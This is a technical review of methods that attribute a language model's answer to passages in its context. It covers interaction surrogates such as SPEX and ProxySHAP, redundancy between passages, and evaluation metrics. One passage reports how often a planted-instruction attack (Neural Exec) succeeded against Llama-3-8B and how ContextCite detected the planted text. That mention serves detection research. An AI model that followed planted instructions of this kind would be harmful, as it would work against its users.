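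On 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the rate was above 80% for every k tested. This is encouraging, but the units were words and image patches, and retrieved passages may combine differently. Single units also raise the rate automatically, since each scores 1 as long as the constant is among the k coefficients. If 80 of the top 100 coefficients belong to single words, the rate is then at least 80% regardless of how the pairs score. The coefficients also came from SPEX, so the test left out any combination that SPEX cannot decode, such as a very long chain.

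Trees can succeed under a weaker condition than the one this rate measures. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) studies greedy trees on uniformly random 0/1 inputs. The condition is that the sets with nonzero coefficients can be listed in an order where each adds at most one new input. The sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2, 3} meet it, even though no pair inside the triple has a nonzero coefficient. If a function depends on only a few inputs and meets the condition, the number of samples a greedy tree needs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, unless coefficients cancel. If the condition fails, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

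The simplest case where the tree fails is parity, where the value depends only on whether a mask keeps exactly one of two passages. Neither passage has any effect on average, so testing one doesn't improve the tree's fit until it has tested the other. With 100 passages and 1,329 masks, a bound by Tan and colleagues gives at most a 25% chance that the tree tests either passage on the way to a given prediction.

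Their negative results cover single trees and forests but not boosted trees, which have many more chances to find the right passage. Boosted trees also did poorly when Butler and colleagues simulated a function made of ten random five-member sets with no smaller terms. Real text rarely has this structure, though a double negative such as "never fails" comes close.

### Copies and chains under random masks

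Copies of a fact and links of a chain are fully hierarchical because all their combinations have equally large Fourier coefficients. There is therefore always a single-passage effect for the tree's first test to find, but with m copies or links, that effect is only 1/2^(m−1) of the total effect L.

In the table, a mask is decisive if it removes every copy or keeps every link. The shares are correct only if nothing else in the context affects the answer, so they would be lower in practice.

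| Copies or links (m) | Variation explained by the first test | Decisive masks out of 1,329 | Decisive masks out of 5,315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 332 | 1,329 |
| 3 | 14% | 166 | 664 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 42 | 166 |
| 8 | 0.39% | 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 1 | 5 |

The tree's first test is the hardest. Once it has tested one of five copies, the masks without that copy behave like a case with four copies, so the effect of each remaining copy doubles, but only half the masks are left to measure it.

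Five copies should be identifiable even at the smallest budget. With eight copies and 1,329 masks, only about five masks remove every copy. About three unrelated passages will also be missing from all five by chance, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the copies. More runs solve this problem for eight copies, but with ten copies, even the largest budget yields only about five masks that remove every copy.

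Keeping only 200 coefficients causes a separate loss. A tree needs just 11 leaves to represent ten copies exactly, but its Fourier form has 1,023 equal coefficients besides the constant. Keeping 200 of them would preserve about 20% of the variation, even if the tree were perfect.

### Reading interactions from the leaves

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees but avoids this expansion by computing interaction scores directly from their leaves.

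A mask reaches a given leaf only if it keeps certain passages and removes certain others. In the film tree, two leaves have the value 1. One requires B and A, which gives the term v_A v_B. The other requires B and A′ but not A, which gives v_A′ v_B (1 − v_A). Adding the two gives

v_A v_B + v_A′ v_B − v_A v_A′ v_B

which is the Möbius form of the example. For larger trees, ProxySHAP uses a formula that gives each leaf's contribution to an interaction score without writing out the terms. The time per score grows with the size of the trees, whereas a Fourier expansion can have up to 4^depth coefficients per tree, or about a million at depth ten. For ten copies of a fact, ProxySHAP can compute the score of any pair from the 11 leaves.

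These scores describe the proxy, which may differ from the language model. ProxySHAP can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the proxy's errors from the same recorded values. With n passages, the variance of this correction for interactions of order k can grow as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. For 100 passages, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 units, or when the number of runs is far above n^(k−1). On CLIP inputs with about 60 to 72 image patches and words, it made the computation about ten times slower without improving the result. A user with 100 passages would therefore usually leave it out and accept some bias.

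Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Many of these datasets were tabular, with boosted trees as the model being explained, which favours a tree proxy. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the advantage also holds for other models, including neural networks for language and images.

### Masks of every size

ProxySHAP also samples masks differently, which matters more for repeated facts than its faster formula does. Thies and colleagues first pick how many units to keep, with every number from 0 to n equally likely, and then pick which ones at random. A mask then removes all m copies of a fact with probability 1/(m + 1), instead of 1/2^m. For ten copies, this is 9% of the masks instead of 0.1%. The same percentages apply to masks that keep a whole ten-link chain. About a tenth of the masks also keep at least 90% of the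 context, so the proxy is fitted to some prompts close to the one the user wrote.

However, the passages are no longer independent, because a mask that keeps one passage probably keeps many others. With ten copies, keeping a given copy raises the average value by 0.18 L, but keeping an unrelated passage appears to raise it by 0.15 L. The first test can easily be on an unrelated passage, and the proxy then depends on later tests and trees to correct the error.

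### Interaction terms that only improve single scores

Some related methods fit interactions without reporting them. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP, the weighted regression that estimates Shapley values. It does not search for important combinations, so the user has to list the terms to include, such as all pairs and triples. The method needs more model runs than there are terms, which means more than 166,750 runs for all pairs and triples of 100 passages. In tests with 60 or more features, the researchers could add only a small selection of triples, and the gains were modest.

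*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) introduces OddSHAP, which uses ProxySPEX to choose the terms. Shapley values depend only on Fourier terms with an odd number of members, so OddSHAP runs every mask together with its opposite, finds the largest odd terms with boosted trees, and fits only those. With 10,000 runs, this reduced the error of the Shapley values at least sixfold compared with a fit without interaction terms. The only text in these tests was film-review excerpts of 14 tokens.

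OddSHAP discards the pair terms that distinguish redundant passages from jointly necessary ones. Each passage in a pair has a Shapley value of L/2 whether the passages are redundant or jointly necessary, so more accurate Shapley estimates cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Choosing masks as the results come in

All these methods draw their masks without using the results of earlier runs. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* uses those results to choose the next mask, through Linear Thompson Sampling. This procedure keeps a range of plausible weights for the context segments, draws one set of weights from it, runs the model with the mask that looks best under those weights, and updates the range with the result. It needs up to 30% fewer model runs than existing approaches.

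However, its model has one weight per segment and no interaction terms. It also favors masks that support the original answer, so it may run even fewer masks that remove every copy of a fact. The adaptive Möbius algorithm of Erginbas and colleagues looks for interactions but requires noise-free values. Butler and colleagues list adaptive masks as a possible improvement to ProxySPEX. For repeated facts, such a method would need to keep removing passages that seem to be substitutes until the answer fails.

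## How much do interaction terms improve the description in practice?

A linear surrogate fails on a pure AND or OR, but this matters only if real answers often depend on such combinations. The best argument for ignoring them comes from the experiments in the paper that introduced ContextCite.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues randomly sampled up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, a set of news articles to summarise. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini generated the answers. Each attribution method scored the context sentences separately for each answer sentence.

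With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on two tests. The first removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. The second was the LDS, which compares rankings over random masks. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also beat the other methods for Llama-3-70B in a smaller test on HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail.

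Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the LDS as high on all three datasets, and Trinh and colleagues' measurements of 0.77 to 0.97 with other models support this. A high score is surprising for HotpotQA because its questions are meant to need several documents.

The scores were also useful for finding planted instructions. Neural Exec, an attack that plants an instruction in the context for the model to follow, succeeded against Llama-3-8B in 91 of 100 test cases. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of those 91. This is an easy case for a linear surrogate because the planted instruction works by itself.

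On HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B also answered better when given only the parts of the context that ContextCite ranked highest. However, the researchers kept the whole document around each top sentence, so any other sentence it depended on in that document stayed in the prompt regardless of its score.

These results show that ContextCite is better than other methods that give each sentence one score. None of those methods included interaction terms, so the results don't measure how much a linear surrogate misses.

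### What a high LDS can hide

A linear surrogate has an LDS of 0.82 on a pure AND or OR of two passages, even though it misses the interaction completely. If the full effect is L, the surrogate gives each passage a weight of L/2. The LDS compares the ranks of the predicted and actual effects across the four combinations of kept and removed passages, which are equally common under random masks. Tied values share the average of their ranks.

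| Passages kept | Sum of scores | Rank of the sum | Rank of the actual value, AND | Rank of the actual value, OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First only | L/2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Second only | L/2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Both | L | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The average rank in every column is 2.5. Subtracting it leaves −1.5, 0, 0 and 1.5 for the sums, and −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 for the AND values. The products of these deviations add up to 3, and their squares add up to 4.5 and 3. The rank correlation is therefore

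3 / √(4.5 × 3) = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82

The OR column gives the same result. Squaring this correlation gives the surrogate's R² of 2/3, because the ranks here are the values rescaled.

Only the ties keep the LDS below 1. Suppose that the value is 0 with neither passage, 0.01 L with the second alone, 0.02 L with the first alone and L with both. This is still almost a pure AND, and the interaction makes up 97% of the total. But the linear surrogate's weights are 0.505 L for the first passage and 0.495 L for the second, so it ranks all four cases correctly and the LDS is 1. R² is 0.68, almost unchanged.

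The same happens with any two passages that always make the answer more likely but have different effects alone. The difference between their weights equals the difference between those effects, so the surrogate always ranks the four cases correctly and the LDS gives no information about the interaction.

In a longer context, other sentences also shift the probability slightly. If these shifts are unrelated to the surrogate's predictions, they randomly order masks that would otherwise tie. The LDS of a pure AND or OR then falls to about 0.61, compared with about 0.92 for an additive pair. A very high LDS is therefore some evidence against a pure AND or OR, but not against interactions in general. R² is better for this purpose because it depends on the sizes of the errors.

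### What SPEX adds on three benchmarks

Kang and colleagues used R² to compare SPEX with linear surrogates and with regressions that include every term up to a chosen order. They used three datasets:

- Sentiment has 160 film reviews, with 20 in each of eight length groups. The passages are words, and the model is DistilBERT, a small classifier.
- HotpotQA has 100 questions, with sentences as passages.
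- DROP has 100 questions, with words as passages.

Llama-3.2-3B, compressed to 8 bits per weight, answered the HotpotQA and DROP questions. The researchers replaced removed words and sentences with a placeholder and tested every surrogate on 10,000 random masks per example.

The table gives the average R² at SPEX's usual settings. The linear column shows the better of LIME and a regression on uniform masks. The next column shows Faith-Banzhaf at the highest order the researchers could compute.

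| Dataset and number of passages | Linear | All terms up to an order | SPEX | SPEX minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment, 64–127 | 0.66 | not feasible | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 128–255 | 0.43 | not feasible | 0.67 | 0.24 |
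| DROP, 256–511 | 0.44 | not feasible | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Kang and colleagues report that interaction surrogates outperform linear methods by up to 20% on long inputs. For inputs of 64 or more passages, the difference in R² ranges from 0.04 to 0.24. On the longest HotpotQA contexts, it is 0.10, using about 30,000 model runs per question.

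The average HotpotQA context has 42 sentences, which puts it in the 32–63 group. In that group, SPEX raises R² from 0.45 to 0.57, but a regression on all pairs reaches 0.59. With 16 to 31 sentences, a regression on all pairs and triples also beats SPEX. For contexts of these sizes, most of the improvement comes from including interaction terms at all, and SPEX's search for the important ones adds nothing to the fit.

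The improvement is largest for the shortest HotpotQA contexts, those with up to 14 sentences. At that length, SPEX makes more model runs than there are possible masks, so many of the test masks were probably also in the training data. The 0.87 therefore mainly measures how well a sparse formula can reproduce a nearly complete table of values, not how well it predicts new ones.

In these short contexts, average R² is 0.38 with single-sentence terms alone. Adding pairs raises it to 0.63, adding triples to 0.77 and adding sets of four to 0.84. For a pure chain of three sentences, R² would be 0.43 with single sentences, 0.86 with pairs and 1 with triples. Combinations of four or more sentences therefore seem to matter, although HotpotQA's annotators marked at most three sentences per question in these examples. Some of the higher-order terms may reflect erratic responses when most of the context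 is blank.

Others may come from the scale, because the value function for HotpotQA was the average log-probability per token. The experiment did not include a linear surrogate fitted to log-odds, so we can't tell from it how much of SPEX's advantage a change of scale would remove.

Interaction terms can also make the fit much worse if the method fits them for another purpose. Faith-Shap, which gives more weight to nearly full and nearly empty masks, had an average R² of −19.14 with pairwise terms on the shortest HotpotQA contexts. A negative R² means that the surrogate predicts worse than a constant. R² has no lower limit, so a few very poor fits can produce an average this low.

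### Removing sentences and finding the marked ones

Users often want to know which passages to remove, and a surrogate can have a higher R² without identifying those passages any better. Kang and colleagues therefore also tested each method by removing the r passages whose joint removal it predicted would change the value most, and measuring the actual change.

Interactions matter here because a linear surrogate splits the joint effect of redundant passages between them. Suppose two copies of a fact have a joint effect of L and an unrelated passage adds 0.6 L. The linear weights are L/2 for each copy and 0.6 L for the unrelated passage. If r is 2, a linear surrogate removes the unrelated passage and one copy, which lowers the value by only 0.6 L, whereas removing both copies would lower it by L.

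Selecting passages to remove with a linear surrogate can also give poor results when two passages are jointly necessary. If an unrelated passage adds 0.4 L, the linear surrogate selects both necessary passages, and removing them lowers the value by L. Removing one of them and the unrelated passage would lower it by 1.4 L.

With 32 to 63 passages, SPEX did about as well as second-order methods on Sentiment and better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, where methods that list every pair required too much computation, SPEX beat the linear methods. These tests start from the full context, so they are closer to a user's situation than tests that measure R² over random masks.

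The way they measure the change is a problem, though, because they divide the change by the original log-probability, which is close to 0 for a confident answer on HotpotQA or DROP. If a single-token answer starts at a probability of 0.99 and its log-probability falls to −5, the relative change is about 500. If it starts at a probability of 0.5 and falls to the same log-probability, the relative change is about 6. The average can therefore depend mostly on the answers the model was most confident in.

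Another test compared the interactions with the sentences that HotpotQA's annotators had marked. The researchers took each method's ten strongest interactions, computed the share of marked sentences in each, and averaged the ten shares. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every number of training masks. It came close to its best score with few masks, while the other two needed many more.

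A method can score high on this measure by returning sentences separately, without finding the right combination, because a set that contains only one marked sentence gets full credit. The comparison also left out linear methods, so it doesn't show that interaction terms help find the marked sentences. Tao and colleagues' removal experiments also showed that models often answer correctly without a marked passage.

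One example does test whether SPEX finds the combination itself. In a context of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. A context of this length has 341,376 possible triples, so a match by chance is very unlikely. SPEX can therefore find a real combination in a long context, but one example isn't enough to tell how often it does.

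### Smaller budgets with ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues tested whether interaction terms still help with fewer model runs. They compared ProxySPEX, SPEX and a linear LASSO on 20 film reviews and on 50 examples each from HotpotQA, DROP and MS-COCO (captioned images). The HotpotQA contexts had 64 to 128 sentences. The researchers evaluated each surrogate on 1,000 test masks per example.

The LASSO's R² levelled off as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX's kept rising. Butler and colleagues put ProxySPEX's average advantage at about 15% to 25%. We would expect the LASSO to plateau if interactions matter, because extra masks can't make up for missing interaction terms.

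ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for the same R². The main evidence comes from film reviews and image captions, so a reduction this large is less certain for question answering.

In the removal test, removing the passages selected with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected with linear methods. Finding the best set to remove is harder with interactions, because the passages with the highest individual scores may not form the best set. Butler and colleagues solve this problem as an integer program, which takes little time compared with running the language model.

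However, SPEX beat the LASSO on removal only for film reviews, which qualifies the earlier finding that SPEX beats linear methods on long inputs. For HotpotQA, the new test used 3,072 to 7,168 masks per question, or 11% to 23% of what SPEX uses at its usual settings. Butler and colleagues conclude that SPEX had too few masks.

That can't be the whole explanation, because SPEX beat the LASSO on the film reviews but not on DROP, even though the inputs from both were 256 to 512 words long and so received similar numbers of masks. In Kang and colleagues' results, even with its full budget, SPEX improved R² by only 0.04 on DROP texts of this length, compared with 0.14 on the reviews, which suggests a difference between the datasets.

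The two papers also differ on how SPEX performs with few masks. Kang and colleagues report that it often beat linear and second-order models even at a sixteenth of its usual number of bins. Butler and colleagues found it competitive with the LASSO only at the larger budgets they tested, but they used longer inputs on average and may have used a different language model.

All of these experiments used more masks than ContextCite's 32. The lowest setting for ProxySPEX on HotpotQA was 768 masks for 64 sentences and 1,792 for 128. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, so with 32 masks many of the pair terms would fit the data by chance. The experiments therefore support adding interaction terms when about a thousand runs per answer are feasible, but they do not show whether the terms help with only 32.

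### What the averages leave out

An average R² doesn't show which questions have interactions. On the longest HotpotQA contexts, SPEX raised the average from 0.53 to 0.63. It might have raised R² by 0.10 on every question, or by 0.50 on one question in five and not at all on the rest. The second pattern would fit Tao and colleagues' finding that at most a sixth of correctly answered HotpotQA questions need both pieces of evidence. If that pattern holds, interaction terms would be essential for only a few answers, and computing them for most questions would be wasteful.

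The average also counts every answer equally, including those that barely depend on the context. If the model can answer from its training alone, the value function varies little, and much of that variation may be noise. If so, every surrogate gets a low R². Reporting the total variation for each answer alongside R² would distinguish these cases from answers with strong interactions.

SPEX and ProxySPEX replace removed text with placeholders, while ContextCite deletes it. Both approaches can create interactions that have little to do with how the model uses evidence. The model may answer erratically when given a text full of placeholders, which is unlike what it normally reads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that deletion can change what the remaining sentences mean, for instance by making "He" refer to someone else.

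The SPEX and ProxySPEX text experiments use words or sentences, but someone checking a search-based system may want to score whole documents. The gains from interaction terms could be smaller with documents, because sentences that depend on each other would often be in the same document. But repeated facts in search results would add redundant pairs.

Neither the SPEX nor the ProxySPEX experiments added copies of a fact to a context to test whether the method would report them as redundant. In the closest test, Butler and colleagues used the image classifier to look for pairs of training images whose joint influence was smaller than the sum of their separate influences. In many of these pairs, the two images looked very similar, as they should if the method detects redundancy.

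The researchers also looked for pairs that were more useful together, but for a test image of a frog, the method returned two redundant pictures of birds. They attribute this to strong higher-order interactions among the bird images. They had ranked pairs by their Möbius coefficients, which can misrepresent a pair's effect when other items are present, as in the film example.

### Larger models and outside assessments

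Most of this evidence comes from small language models. Kang and colleagues used one with 3 billion parameters. For HotpotQA, Butler and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B in the main text but Kang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model in the appendix, so it is unclear which one produced their results. A stronger model might combine facts from different documents more often, or it might be able to answer more questions without the context.

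Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on GPT-4o mini, with a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. Nobody is in danger, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley". They suggest that these words lead the model to answer the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but they did not report testing it by changing the four words.

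They did test part of the explanation for Llama-3.2-3B, which answered the puzzle correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever could cause physical strain. This sentence should make the right answer more obvious, yet removing it raised accuracy to 20.8%.

Butler and colleagues ran a more systematic test on Llama-3.1-8B, using parts of the model instead of passages. They switched off random selections of 96 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They then used each surrogate to choose which heads to keep and measured accuracy on the remaining 111 questions. Accuracy was higher with the heads chosen by ProxySPEX than with those chosen by the LASSO at every level of pruning. This is good evidence that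 interaction terms can improve a decision, since the 111 questions were not used to fit the surrogates. A similar test could be done with passages.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, graded SPEX on five levels of evidence, from a basic match between the explanation and the model to confirmation in new experiments. They judged that it partly met three levels and did not address the other two. They noted that Kang and colleagues tested it on only a handful of datasets. They also questioned the comparison with HotpotQA's annotations, because annotators marked a flat set of evidence while SPEX returns combinations. The assessment includes no new experiments and is not independent, since Yu is a co-author of both SPEX and ProxySPEX.

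Thies and colleagues, from a different group, provide a more independent check. They measured how accurately several methods estimate interaction scores, mostly on problems where they could compute the exact scores. Among the methods that predate their own ProxySHAP, ProxySPEX had the lowest error when there were few model runs, and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression on listed interaction terms, had the lowest when there were many. This supports using trees when runs are limited, although they did not test passages in question answering.

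ProxySHAP sometimes had lower errors with a regression on listed terms than with trees. Kang and colleagues' results for 16 to 63 HotpotQA sentences agree with this. When a context has few enough passages to list all the pairs and triples, an ordinary regression can do as well as the more elaborate methods.

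## What can be done without a full interaction surrogate?

Even ProxySPEX needs more than a thousand model runs for 100 passages. Many users have a narrower question, such as whether two particular passages duplicate each other or which passages they can delete. Several procedures can help answer such questions with less compute.

### Four runs for a suspected pair

To test two passages, run the model with both, with each alone and with neither, keeping the rest of the context the same, and compute

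f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00)

The interaction between two passages is f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00), where the digits show which of the two the mask keeps and all other passages stay in the context. It is negative for redundant passages and positive for jointly necessary ones. Here f is the model's score for the original response, best measured in log-odds. If the full-context value, f(11), is already recorded, the test takes three new runs.

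The table applies this to the film example, where A and A′ name the director, B gives the birthplace, and a complete chain is worth L.

| Pair | Rest of the context | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | B present | L | L | L | 0 | −L |
| A and A′ | B absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | A′ present | L | 0 | L | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | A′ absent | L | 0 | 0 | 0 | L |

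The test finds the duplicate when B is present. But in the full context it gives 0 for A and B, because A adds nothing while A′ is there, even though the answer needs both a name and a birthplace. It therefore makes sense to find duplicates and remove the spare copies before testing for chains.

A third copy of the director's name would also make the test for duplicates fail. If that copy stays in all four runs, every value is L and the result is 0 for any pair of copies, so the test works only after the third copy is removed.

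Testing every pair among ten documents takes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 runs. For 98 sentences it takes 4,852, so in a long context one has to choose which pairs to test. Two passages with similar content are obvious candidates, as are passages whose linear weight is far from their leave-one-out score. If the four values used to test a pair have independent errors of equal size, the error of the result is twice that of a single value. Testing a few unrelated pairs shows how large a result these errors alone can produce.

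In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) ran three of the four conditions on ten models that accept both text and images. They gave each model two inputs together, then each input alone, and checked which single inputs produced the same answer as both. When the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, neither input alone reproduced the joint answer in 38% of cases.

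One of their tasks used questions about driving scenes, with six camera views split into two halves so that only one half contained the camera marked as supporting the answer. Either half alone still reproduced the joint answer in 59.3% of cases. The models may have guessed many of these answers from the question, and the fourth run, without any images, would have shown how many.

Another of their tasks presented the same network problem once as text and once as an image. The two versions contain the same information, but both reproduced the joint answer on their own in only 54.6% of cases. In about a third, only one did. Two passages that look like duplicates to a reader may therefore not be interchangeable for the model.

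### Grouping copies before attributing

If we know where the copies of a fact are, we can treat them as one passage that a mask keeps or removes as a whole. When five copies with a combined effect of L are masked separately, each has a linear weight of only L/16, and one in 32 random masks removes them all. As a group, they have a weight of L, and half of the masks remove them. Leave-one-out scores also work on the group, because removing it removes the fact.

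Grouping solves only the redundancy problem. In the film example, it turns A and A′ into a single passage that is jointly necessary with B, and a linear surrogate still has an R² of only 2/3 for that pair.

The difficulty is finding the copies. Yuan and colleagues built a detector for long documents that needs no training:

1. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, looks at the region under test along with the question and answer. It writes down the fact that the region supplies and the key strings, such as numbers and names, as they appear on the page.
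2. A search collects other text blocks from pages that contain a key string or rank highly in a keyword search for the fact.
3. The same model looks at each block, up to 33 in all, and says whether that block alone establishes the same fact with the same value.
4. The mask covers the original region and every block the model accepted.

They compared this with a simpler rule that masks every block containing a key string, without the check in step 3. For questions with a copy in the input, the first three columns of numbers show the share of correct answers that stayed correct under each mask.

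| What the mask covers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-4B (text) | Added blocks that are copies | Controls whose correctness changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated region only | 86.2% | 76.9% | 76.0% | – | – |
| Region and every key-string match | 20.7% | 19.2% | 8.0% | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| Region and verified copies | 37.9% | 34.6% | 32.0% | 60.6% | 3.3% |
| Every annotated instance | 24.1% | 23.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

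For each of the three models, the verified masks closed about 78% of the gap between masking one region and masking every annotated instance. Masking random text of the same area instead of the detected copies changed survival by less than five percentage points, so masking more text does not by itself explain the effect.

The key-string rule looks even more effective, but it masks 3.1 times as much area as the verified method. A string such as "41%" can appear in several places with unrelated meanings. The last column of the table shows the harm from extra masking on control questions, where it could only remove unrelated text because there was no known copy.

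The detector also misses many copies. Across whole documents, it found 47% of the pages that were annotated as containing a copy, and half of the pages it flagged had that annotation. A reviewer found that 10 of the 28 supposed false alarms were real copies missing from the annotations. Counting them raises precision to 68% and recall to 55%, which is still below Yuan and colleagues' 70% target for recall. The masking results are better than one would expect from these figures because a mask needs to cover only the copies in the six-page input. For Qwen2.5-VL, the detector found a copy in that input for 21 of 29 questions.

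Copies in another medium are especially easy to miss. In a separate test on MMDocRAG, Yuan and colleagues asked two vision-language models whether a candidate quote established a fact by itself. One model missed 24 of the 49 copies that crossed between text and image, and the other missed 13.

If the detector misses a paraphrase, the model can still give the answer after masking, and the fact looks unimportant. If the detector accepts a false match, the mask may also remove something else the model needed, and if the answer then fails, the fact looks more important than it is. A correct match causes the same problem when the passage also contains another fact the answer needs.

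If the model still gives the answer after the group is removed, an extra run with the whole context removed helps check for missed copies. If the model then fails to give the answer, it was relying on something in the context outside the group, perhaps an undetected copy. The key-string rule can also serve as a quick screen, since an answer that persists under such a broad mask probably doesn't depend on any copy containing those strings.

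### Choosing a set instead of ranking passages

Ranked scores are a poor guide to which passages to delete or keep. Removing the top k can leave behind another copy of an important fact, and keeping only the top k can drop one of several passages that are needed together.

Suppose a four-link chain is worth L and two unrelated passages add 0.2 L each. Every link has a linear weight of L/8, or 0.125 L, so the four highest-scoring passages are the two unrelated ones and two of the links. Keeping those four gives 0.4 L, compared with L for keeping the whole chain.

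Butler and colleagues choose sets with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables can only take whole values. They write the surrogate in Möbius form and use one 0/1 variable for each passage and one for each larger set in the formula. The predicted value is then a weighted sum of these variables. Two constraints keep them consistent:

- The variable for a set can be 1 only if the variables for all its subsets are 1.
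- It must be 1 if the mask keeps every passage in the set.

Another constraint fixes how many passages to keep. Take the earlier example of two copies worth L together and an unrelated passage worth 0.6 L. The predicted value is

L·y₁ + L·y₂ − L·y₁₂ + 0.6 L·y₃

where y₁ and y₂ stand for the copies, y₁₂ for the pair and y₃ for the unrelated passage. To remove two of the three passages, the program looks for the one whose value alone is lowest. That is the unrelated passage, so it removes both copies, where a linear surrogate would leave one behind. When the goal is to keep the most useful passages, the second constraint prevents the program from keeping both copies while leaving y₁₂ at 0, which would count the fact twice.

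The program needs a surrogate with interaction terms. In their experiment on attention heads, Butler and colleagues also tried selecting sets without a surrogate. For each number of heads to keep, they tested 5,000 random selections of that size and took the most accurate one. On new questions, those selections did worse than the ones made with ProxySPEX, which was also fitted to 5,000 random masks. Random search is therefore a poor substitute when there are 96 items to choose from.

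If the goal is to remove only one or two of ten documents, a surrogate is unnecessary. The 56 runs that test every pair already include the exact effect of each such removal, so one can pick the removal with the largest effect.

The program could also look for the smallest sufficient set by minimising the number of passages kept while requiring the predicted value to stay above a threshold. Butler and colleagues fixed the number of passages instead. In the film example, such a search would return B and one of the two copies, without showing that the other copy would have worked as well. An optimiser also tends to exploit errors in the surrogate, because it picks the set with the most extreme prediction. Running the model once on the chosen set shows whether that prediction was right.

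### Faster leave-one-out scores

Other recent methods keep one score per passage but are designed to need fewer runs. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues published a way to estimate all leave-one-out values without a separate run for each passage. For an error of ε, the number of model calls grows as √log(1/ε)/ε and does not depend on the length of the context. They also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of model calls can improve on this rate.

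The method gives each token or passage a variable w that goes from 0 (present) to 1 (removed). Raising w weakens the model's attention to that part of the context. The value function then has a Taylor series around the full context, where every w is 0. One run with backpropagation gives the constant and linear terms exactly. To estimate the higher-order terms, the method changes all the variables together in many random directions and computes how the gradient changes. It then removes the passages with the largest estimated errors one at a time to compute their values exactly.

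The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the collection of all Taylor coefficients of order r, and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ the square root of the sum of their squares. The value function is stable if, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where α is a function that limits the size of the coefficients. If α(4) is finite, the coefficients shrink at least as fast as 1/4ʳ, and with high probability every estimate is within ε·α(4) of the true value.

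Some of these coefficients belong to products of different dials, which describe interactions. Computing a leave-one-out value means moving only one dial, so it doesn't use them. In this method they contribute only random error, and a context with strong interactions can have a larger α(4), which weakens the guarantee.

In an idealised case, two copies of a fact have the value L(1 − w₁w₂). Their leave-one-out scores are zero however well the method estimates them, but the gradient reveals the interaction. As w₁ goes from 0 to 1, the slope with respect to w₂ goes from 0 to −L. Varying w₁ or w₂ one at a time could therefore show which passages can replace each other. Liaw and colleagues use random directions instead. A real model's response to weakened attention may also be less simple than this formula.

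The method requires access to the model's gradients and attention, so it doesn't work through an ordinary commercial interface. There is no standard way to remove a passage gradually, and some ways may not be stable. On Llama-3.2-1B, Liaw and colleagues found that the coefficients shrink in a way consistent with stability. The rate also leaves out constant factors, so with 100 passages, removing each one in turn may take less computation.

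### Bandit-based attribution

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* uses earlier results to choose each new mask, and it works with very few model calls. With 40 calls per HotpotQA question, removing its top-ranked sentence lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.521, compared with 0.475 for KernelSHAP and 0.429 for ContextCite. The bandit method barely improved beyond 60 calls. At 100 calls, removing KernelSHAP's top three or top five sentences had a larger effect than removing the bandit's, which fits the paper's warning that the method may settle on a suboptimal solution.

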